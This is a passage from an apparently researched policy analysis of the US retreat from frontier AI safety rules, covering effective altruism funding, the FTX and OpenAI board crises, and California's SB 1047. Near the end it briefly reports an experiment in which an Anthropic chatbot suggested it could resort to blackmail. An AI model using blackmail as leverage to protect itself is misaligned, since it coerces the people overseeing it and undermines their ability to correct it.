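| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | $55 million for its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 | Its experts testified to Congress |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| RAND | $15.5 million in spring 2023 | Helped to draft Biden's executive order |

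Some of the donors also had ties to the AI company Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in it, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to the company's president. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, but critics could still reasonably ask whose interests the policy would serve.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried's own trading firm had been using their deposits. FTX went bankrupt within days. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for stealing as much as $10 billion.

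OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the surge in frontier policy followed. RAND received its grants the following spring. The jury reached its verdict on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit and three days after Biden signed his order. Officials were therefore working closely with EA-funded experts throughout the year when the scandal was freshest, so FTX can't explain the later decline by itself.

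The FTX scandal could have given critics something to use later. When Politico reported on the AI advisers in October 2023, it introduced EA as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". Readers who had never heard of Open Philanthropy would have first learned of it in an article that linked the movement to a man then on trial for fraud in New York.

The damage to EA's reputation is unlikely to have affected politics through voters, because very few of them know what EA is. Most of the evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. In its 2025 survey, 12% of American adults claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. So they asked people to explain EA in their own words, and about 1% clearly could.

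| Survey | Adults surveyed | Claimed to have heard of EA | Passed the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before FTX fell | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, after FTX fell | 1,000 | 22% | Not checked |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | Similar to 2025 | Similar to 2025 |
| February to April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | About 1% |

The first two rows come from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, which argues that YouGov's figure is far too high. The researchers' checks may have changed between 2022 and 2025, so the lower figure doesn't prove that fewer people know of EA. But nothing here suggests that FTX made the movement famous.

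Among people who knew of EA in 2025, 65% to 70% liked it and 20% to 28% didn't. This group was about 56 people, or 1% of the sample, so each person moves the result by nearly two points. Those who had heard of FTX rated EA lower, as we would expect if the scandal did harm, but people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways. The researchers also described EA, including its concern with AI, to people who had not heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans.

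None of these surveys measured opinion among congressional staff or White House officials. Graduates of elite universities, who include many of the people who write policy, were more likely to have heard of EA. EA's reputation could have collapsed in Washington without changing the national figures.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

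Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that EA had nearly destroyed a successful company out of fear of its products. The directors had complained about Altman's honesty, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. By then the safety explanation had had four months to spread, and it could affect EA's reputation even if it was wrong.

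The OpenAI board crisis fits the dates better than FTX's collapse does, since it came a few months before Obernolte and Lieu explained their doubts about frontier rules to Politico. But Lieu had doubts before that interview. At a film screening on Capitol Hill in November 2023, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open models. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that he was noncommittal, and that minutes later he told the reporter he wasn't sure AI posed such earth-shaking threats. The board crisis happened that same month, so it had little time to change his mind, and he gave a different reason for his unease.

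The administration did not pull back either. In the following year it obtained a testing agreement from OpenAI, with Altman in charge, and proposed the compulsory reporting rule. The crisis could even have strengthened the case for regulation. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that it had shown AI companies could not govern themselves, so governments had to step in. The clearest effect of the crisis was inside the industry, where OpenAI's directors had learned that they could lose their seats for challenging the chief executive.

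### What officials said about EA

Any officials who felt misled had an obvious chance to say so in Politico's reports, but none of those quoted said that learning about EA's role had changed their view of AI policy. Several criticised the advocates or their ideas, for reasons that didn't depend on who paid the advocates.

| Who | When | Stated objection | Evidence that EA's reputation changed their view |
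|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Cory Booker (Democrat) | September 2023 | The field lacked diversity, and AI was already affecting people | None; he spoke before Politico's reports |
| Rep. Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | October 2023 | Existential risks were "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" | None; she rejected the risks themselves |
| Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat) | November 2023 | Advocates said little about biased facial recognition | Weak; he disliked their priorities but thought them sincere |
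| House Science Committee leaders | December 2023 | A planned research partnership lacked openness and competition | Indirect |
| Sen. Ted Cruz (Republican) | November 2024 and April 2025 | Foreign influence and censorship | None; he didn't mention EA |
| David Sacks, White House | October and November 2025 | Self-interest and donor-funded fear | None; he already opposed Biden's rules |

The House Science Committee came closest to acting on the movement's reputation. On 14 December 2023 its leaders wrote to NIST about research funding for the new AI Safety Institute. The six signers included Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Foushee's office. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the legislators asked for details of how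 the institute would award and oversee its money. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* adds that NIST was planning to work with RAND and that they accused outside safety groups of hiding behind secrecy.

They might have objected to any grant that NIST hadn't opened to competition. But they objected two months after Politico's first report, so the coverage had plausibly made them wary. A letter or email in which committee staff shared that report would settle the question.

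In March 2024 anonymous sources told the news site VentureBeat that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, because they feared his links to EA would compromise the institute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the institute and Christiano on similar grounds. If the sources were right, this is the best example of officials objecting to EA itself, but the Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway.

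Only one person in Politico's reports said the movement had changed his own behaviour. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft in the Netherlands and holds no American office, had stopped describing his field as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now". Others may have reacted the same way without telling a reporter.

### Opponents who used the label, and one who didn't

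Cruz had a good opportunity to use EA's reputation in a letter of 21 November 2024, but he mentioned neither EA nor Bankman-Fried. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was helping to host a conference in San Francisco. The centre had grown out of an Oxford institute associated with EA and had received Open Philanthropy money. Cruz accused it of lobbying without registering as a foreign agent, said it seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", and warned that European rules would bring censorship to America.

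He may have left out the American donor because mentioning one would have weakened his claim that foreigners controlled the centre. But he spent several paragraphs on censorship, which his legal argument didn't need either. He evidently expected that charge to persuade his audience more.

Cruz's second target, the Future of Privacy Forum, was not a typical EA group, and the connection he thought would damage it was with Biden. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls the group "woke" and objects to its work on discrimination by algorithms. Cruz also complained that the group had retitled an old press release to remove a reference to Biden's executive order.

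Sacks first accused Anthropic of acting out of commercial interest, and later attacked EA by name. In October 2025, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* his claim that Anthropic wanted to capture its regulators and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for those who wanted to go faster.

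The following month Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network that he said EA billionaires had funded with $1 billion. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, and on a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Research cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, which suggests that any spending meant to make people fear extinction had little effect.

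Sacks had been helping to dismantle Biden's policy for ten months by then, so EA's reputation can't have converted him. His attacks are evidence of how he argued for his position. He made them while the White House was preparing its order against state AI laws, and they may have helped to rally Republicans behind the order.

### Measures with no connection to EA

The measures closest to EA did not fare worst, as we would expect if EA's bad name had driven the retreat. The Trump administration ended work on bias and equity that had little to do with the movement. Much of it was work that the movement's critics had wanted more of. The renamed AI Safety Institute went on testing whether models could help with biological weapons, one of the dangers EA donors cared about most. When Britain renamed its own institute in 2025, it similarly said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom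 of speech, as Kraus notes.

The pattern has exceptions. The reporting duty for frontier developers disappeared, and the Commerce Department did not include loss of human control among the dangers it listed for the institute. Dislike of "woke" policy may have ended the work on bias, and dislike of EA may have ended the reporting duty. But Trump attacked the order over censorship, and no one has produced a statement from the time in which he or his advisers blamed EA.

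Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Foushee had accused people worried about extinction of distracting Congress from bias, but Cruz treated concern about bias as the real meaning of safety. The press had already begun to blur the two camps in 2023, when the Daily Caller News Foundation, summarising Politico's report, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". A Republican who couldn't tell people worried about extinction from those worried about bias might have rejected both without having heard of FTX.

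On 23 May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat asked for a larger role for the AI Safety Institute (House China Committee, 2025). The Washington Examiner observed that year that EA supporters and national security hawks also tended to agree about restricting chip exports. For these Republicans, a shared concern about China seems to have mattered more than who had funded the experts.

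### Donors and companies

EA's defenders say its donors did nothing unusual. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of staff on loan to Congress and federal agencies, and groups such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows. Even Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a sharp critic of the movement, compared its network to one built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

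They also deny that the donors were trying to enrich themselves. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller competitors. Deborah Raji thought the rules would favour large companies, because only they could afford a licence. Levine's argument is stronger for rules with a high compute threshold, which exempt small developers, and Raji's for licences that a start-up would need before it could compete.

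David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had led the board of the congressional ethics office, cared more about disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation. A legislator could know that a fellow came from Horizon but not who had paid to start it.

Companies had a more direct financial interest in the rules than the donors did, and they also funded advisers. Senator Mike Rounds had two AI staffers funded by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. Politico scrutinized the industry too, examining IBM and Meta's campaign in much the same tone in May 2024. Legislators may have been more forgiving of the companies. Obernolte signed the letter about secretive safety groups in December 2023, yet by April he had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He is only one legislator, though,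 and he may have understood IBM's commercial interests and allowed for them.

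## Accounts by advocates and critics: errors and overreach

Advocates of frontier safety policy may also have lost support through their own choices about what to ask for, how to argue and whom to work with. The evidence comes mostly from people who took part in the debate or followed it closely and later wrote about what had gone wrong. They know about meetings and motives that lobbying filings don't record. But they knew the outcome before they looked for its causes, and many recommend the kind of work they already do. Advocates and their harshest critics also both have a reason to exaggerate the effect of these choices, because both would like to believe that the advocates mattered.

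### Leicht's case for patience

In December 2024, Leicht, then a policy specialist at the AI think tank KIRA, reviewed the previous two years. He thought the dangers were real but complained that advocates had tried to win too much too early. He doubted that their efforts had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

Leicht thinks advocates' first mistake was to seek rules for systems that did not exist yet. To win limits on training, they had to persuade politicians with predictions, and they lost credibility when the dangers came more slowly than politicians had expected. He thinks opponents would have found it much harder to politicise the subject once the risks were tangible.

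Leicht also thinks advocates' alliances made safety look partisan. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, and opponents could easily say the union just wanted less AI. When advocates supported evaluation requirements that suited the leading developers, other critics accused them of helping those companies capture their regulators. Many opponents of SB 1047 kept fighting it after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht expected these opponents to organise faster next time, because they now knew each other and knew which arguments worked.

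Leicht would have spent the first policy window on funding AI safety institutes, writing them into law and protecting them from political attack. Companies had little reason to oppose a new testing body, and its advice would carry weight when politicians became interested again.

Events since then support part of this. The American institute survived under a new name, while the reporting duty for developers did not. But the bill to put the institute into law lapsed, so the modest approach could also fail. Biden's order fits Leicht's first charge poorly, because its main threshold was so high that no known model exceeded it, so it burdened developers very little at first. Within five weeks of the order, Trump promised to cancel it anyway, and he complained about censorship.

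### Weiss-Blatt's case against alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose work David Sacks later cited, blames the backlash on the alarm about AI. In *2024* (2024), her review of that year for Techdirt, she recalls some of the most extreme statements of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. By her account, people who made such statements gained access to legislators and asked for similarly extreme laws, and these proposals turned researchers, startups and open-source developers against them.

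Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2023 that the campaign might backfire, so her argument is not just hindsight. But her main examples don't fit the American retreat well. One is the European Union's AI Act, much of which has nothing to do with human extinction. Its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, regretted that the rules might be too broad and too uncertain for companies. Her other example is SB 1047, a state bill. She doesn't identify a federal official who supported frontier rules and then gave up on them because of alarming talk.

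Her explanation also has to account for what the warnings achieved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) credits the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause with prompting Senate hearings. The institute has an interest in saying so, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judges that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. But if the warnings did help create the policies of 2023, quieter advocacy might have provoked less backlash but also produced less safety policy in the first place.

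### Which models the proposed limits would have covered

Weiss-Blatt's most specific charge is that safety groups "sought to ban currently existing AI models". The dispute was mostly about open models. In January 2024 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, collected several groups' proposals in an essay reproduced by Ben's Bites (2024). The essay quotes a 2023 submission to the government from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction risk. The centre suggested treating a model as "powerful" if training it took 10^23 operations, about as many as GPT-3 took in 2020. A model would also qualify if it had about 80 billion parameters or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

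Two versions of Llama 2, an open model Meta released in July 2023, would have exceeded the compute limit. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion parameters took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about eight times the limit. The 13-billion version took about 1.6 × 10^23, also above the limit, and the 7-billion version took about 8.4 × 10^22, just below it.

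Other groups chose different limits. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote its proposal for the governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024, and the Future of Life Institute wrote *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) for Congress.

| Proposal | Threshold | What would happen above it | Models it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 operations, about 80 billion parameters, or 70% on MMLU | Duties that 1a3orn thought no open model could meet | The two larger versions of Llama 2 |
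| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2023 | 10^26 operations, or dangerous capabilities | A government would have to approve a safety plan before training | None known at the time to exceed the compute limit |
| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3 × 10^24 operations, or 85% on MMLU | No open release | Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | 10^25 operations | No open release | The leading models of 2024, including Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B that July |
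| Future of Life Institute, June 2024 | For example 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, or a test score | Independent audit and a licence to distribute | Every version of Llama 3 |

The last row covers more models than its compute limit suggests, because a model had to exceed only one of the thresholds. Even the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which exceeded the token limit seven times over, although its training took only roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, far below 10^25. Techdirt quotes the institute as saying that a limit of 10^25 "would apply to fewer than 10 current systems". That is plausible for the compute limit alone, since no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 by April 2024, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

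Weiss-Blatt is therefore right that some proposals covered models people were already using. But "ban" is too strong for a rule that required an audit and a licence. She also says these groups claimed that crossing their thresholds would bring doom, but several did not. MIRI (2024), one of the most pessimistic groups, told the government that current systems were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, since training compute is not a precise measure of harm.

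### Why advocates set the limits so low

The Center for AI Policy (2023) had to defend its proposed limits when it announced itself on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. Its first proposal would have required licences for models that scored 70% on the MMLU benchmark, just above Llama 2's 68.9%. The centre reasoned that people could already use Llama 2, so there was little point in restricting anything weaker. It said that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, but it wanted the government to be able to refuse licences well before any model could.

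Critics replied that dozens of adapted versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. 1a3orn argued that a regulator facing thousands of harmless applications would either become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish or start approving everything. The centre dropped a separate criterion based on the amount of training data, promised to exempt existing open models, and corrected its claim that the rules would affect only a few companies.

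Another commenter explained why a limit that kept up with the danger would become unpopular. If a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 operations using today's methods, and better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, developers could reach the same capability with about 10^24 operations after ten years. A limit fixed at 10^27 would miss those models, but lowering it to catch them would cover more and more ordinary developers. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the rule of thumb and counting only the parameters active for each token, so a limit of 10^25 would have missed it.

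Llama 2 did far less harm than some advocates had feared. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, had urged the government to stop its release. By 1a3orn's account, Ladish thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. Developers downloaded its most popular version more than 500,000 times in 2023, adapted it thousands of times and used it for safety research. Nobody has publicly traced a billion dollars of damage to Llama 2, though open models have since become much more capable.

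The Center for AI Safety also gave a public reassurance that didn't match its own proposal. A 2023 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* said licensing would probably leave startups and open-source developers unaffected, because current proposals covered only a handful of systems such as GPT-4. The centre's own suggested limit was lower, at the level of GPT-3. The newsletter was describing several groups' proposals, which may explain the difference, but an open-source developer who compared it with the centre's proposal had good reason to distrust the reassurance.

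None of these limits became American law, so they could have contributed to the retreat only by mobilising opponents. Some evidence suggests they did. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that safety rules could concentrate power in a few organisations, and 1a3orn ended by urging the open-source movement to "get its legislative act together". Open-source developers and academics later opposed SB 1047. But Andreessen and other investors had commercial reasons to organise regardless of what safety groups proposed.

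### The opposite diagnosis: too cautious and too close to the companies

Other advocates think the movement asked for too little or spent too much time with the wrong people. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy complained that many groups were doing research and building credibility for later, while the Center wanted "significant, shippable policy now". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most policy work by people around LessWrong had been "quite harmful", partly because it had given AI companies so much power and legitimacy.

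Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar criticism in 2026, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, saw a "massive awareness gap with the public". For a decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

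A harsher criticism appears in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024), part of an interview series on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their work. Techdirt quotes its charge that AI safety is "too structurally power-seeking", because the movement seeks influence in companies and governments and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. If the charge is right, even a movement with modest proposals could cause resentment by quietly building institutions.

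These critics have little evidence that a public campaign would have worked. Polls showed wide support for caution in 2023, but few voters treated AI as a high priority, and the pause letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, didn't lead to a law. But nobody ran a large, sustained public campaign for frontier rules before the 2024 election, so there is also little evidence that one would have failed.

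People arguing on LessWrong did see the dilemma before they knew the result. The Center for AI Policy admitted that its work might polarise AI, and said that some senior people it had consulted were pessimistic about the project for similar reasons.

### Remedies that work against each other

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy estimated that one more full-time employee would cost $150,000. On Leicht's advice, that person would have avoided a public fight and helped committee staff write the AI Safety Institute into law. Kokotajlo would presumably have wanted a proposal that companies disliked, and Miotti would have wanted a campaign to tell voters about it. A larger movement could have hired three people, but their work would have conflicted. The institute needed companies to agree to testing, which is harder to arrange while allies are campaigning against them, and quiet committee work gives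 voters no reason to care.

Both sides agree that appearing too close to AI companies can hurt advocates. They disagree mainly about whether AI will cause moderate, visible harms before it causes severe ones. If it does, advocates can build institutions and wait for the public to become concerned. If the first severe incident comes without warning, waiting could be disastrous. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker in that case. He adds that if advocates believed 2023 was their only chance, they should have gone "more all in".

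### Could different conduct have prevented the retreat?

Advocates would have needed to get a bill passed by the end of 2024 to keep frontier policy moving in Congress. The AI Safety Institute bill had the best chance. Its supporters could have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which would have protected the institute but placed no duties on developers. A public campaign would have had to make legislators fear voters within about 18 months, and the organisations available to start it struggled to afford one more employee.

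Advocates had even less control over the revocation of Biden's order. They could have asked the White House to put the reporting duty in a separate order, away from civil rights and the other subjects that angered Republicans. But that would have helped only if Trump had kept the separate order, and he revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions in one batch.

More careful rhetoric from safety advocates might have changed official language somewhat. When Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", he relied on an image that the most alarming advocates had helped create. Officials would still have wanted to talk about beating China, but if advocates had spoken more about defending hospitals and military networks, officials might have found it harder to treat safety as the opposite of winning.

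The attempt to stop states from legislating is the hardest part of the retreat to blame on advocates' choice of allies. SB 1047 helped opponents to organise, but the only state law Trump named in his December 2025 order was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Leicht had worried about an alliance with actors, but seven months later the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's concern for musicians helped to preserve the states' power to regulate AI.

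### What advocates have changed

Some groups have adopted the administration's language. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, its 2025 advice on Trump's action plan, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised policies that would "protect U.S. leadership and global stability". The Future of Life Institute's advice, *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*, came from Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, who had spent 20 years as a senior adviser to the Republican now leading the Senate. He was presumably more familiar to Republicans than the scientists who had led the pause campaign. The final plan supported frontier testing and research into controlling AI, but national security officials wanted testing too, so that support is only weak evidence that the new approach worked.

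Whittlestone supports looking for shared goals, as long as advocates don't disguise safety measures as something else. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines and preparing governments for cyberattacks on essential services. Both would be useful even to someone who doubts the more extreme risks.

Proposals on open models have also changed. The Centre for Future Generations had wanted to prohibit releasing the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but in July 2025 it published a more flexible approach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models and recommends different treatment for different levels of risk. It still warns that developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights.

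MIRI has become bolder in its proposals for future AI systems and has clarified its position on existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications. The proposal answers the complaint that advocates would take away tools people already use, but it demands far more of governments than Biden's reporting duty did.

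Public campaigning has grown most. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines linked future dangers to recent cases of delusion and suicide involving AI. Advocates in 2023 had often left such harms to others. When the Future of Life Institute campaigned against superintelligence in October 2025, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said AI companies were "wildly out of step with what the public wants", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

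The institute has since funded 30 projects to produce content about AI safety, and other groups have recruited popular video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. A better sign of political reach is that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI.

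Ladish, who had wanted the government to stop Llama 2, now teaches creators how to explain AI risk to the public. Another speaker at the same event, Drew Spartz, described a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video attracted little interest at first, but got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper.

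## Comparisons: the states, and governments that had no US election

On 29 September 2024, five weeks before Trump won the presidential election, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the most demanding frontier AI bill that an American legislature had passed. Newsom is a Democrat, and Democrats held majorities in both chambers. A year later, with Trump in office, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author. Anyone who attributes the retreat to Trump's victory has to explain why California rejected frontier rules before he won and adopted some afterwards.

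### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) to prevent what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

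A model came under the bill only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Biden's order had used the same number of operations but had no cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million, apart from adjustments for inflation. Someone who adapted a covered model took on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

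Developers of covered models had duties at each stage:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
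- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court could also award damages, or order a company to stop before any harm had occurred. Other sections protected employees who reported dangers, required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

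The bill did not require a licence. But it could stop a release, which Biden's reporting duty could not.

### Amendments in both directions

SB 1047 became stricter in June 2024 and looser in August. An early version let developers exempt a model by showing, before they trained it, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer has to train a model before testing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the rule was confusing, but it removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess it. The committee also made outside audits compulsory. In return, it limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

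Wiener made larger concessions on 15 August, which Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false statements, and limited fines for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

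He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The original wording would have required a developer to provide assurance that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The new wording would have required it to take the precautions a reasonable person would take, which is the usual test in negligence cases. That change would have given a much better defence to a company that tested its model thoroughly and missed a danger nobody could have foreseen.

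Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In a letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between" its suggestions and the original bill. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but wasn't certain. But Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

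### Supporters and opponents

The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 28 August it received 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures (Fortune, 2024).

Among the large AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which favoured the bill, pointed out these positions, which counted against some opponents' claim that the bill was a plot by the large companies to burden smaller rivals. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it preferred federal regulation and argued that a single national framework would help America stay ahead of China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single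 provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Business groups criticised the provisions, especially those on liability. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared the bill to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. By then this was an exaggeration, because the amended text made a developer responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", and required only reasonable care. The chamber also asked a harder question, whether it is ever reasonable for a developer to publish a model's weights when it can't rule out that someone will retrain the model on weapons data. The bill left that for courts to decide, so a cautious company might have kept its models closed.

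Some of the bill's most influential opponents were Democrats in Congress. Eight of California's House members asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Anna Eshoo, a member of the House AI task force, argued that the science of testing models was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and pointed out that a model published in another state would still reach California through the internet. They also warned against damaging America's lead over China.

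Lofgren and Eshoo had each spent years on AI policy and had no objection in principle to regulating technology companies. Their letter is good evidence that some Democrats had their own doubts about binding rules for frontier AI in August 2024. It doesn't show whether they would have voted for a federal version, since one of their complaints was that California was regulating something that should be left to the federal government.

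### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and would apply strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

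The objection to the thresholds grew stronger within months, because DeepSeek's V3 fell far below both limits. But covering smaller models, the usual remedy, would have extended the rules to the startups and academics who were already protesting, so Wiener could not have satisfied both complaints by moving the thresholds.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said a California-only law might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He did not mention China, effective altruism or the coming election. A public message may leave out a politician's real motives, but little in this one suggests that he was preparing for a Trump victory. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance as a sign that experts were making progress, although Trump had already promised to cancel the order the institute was helping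 to carry out.

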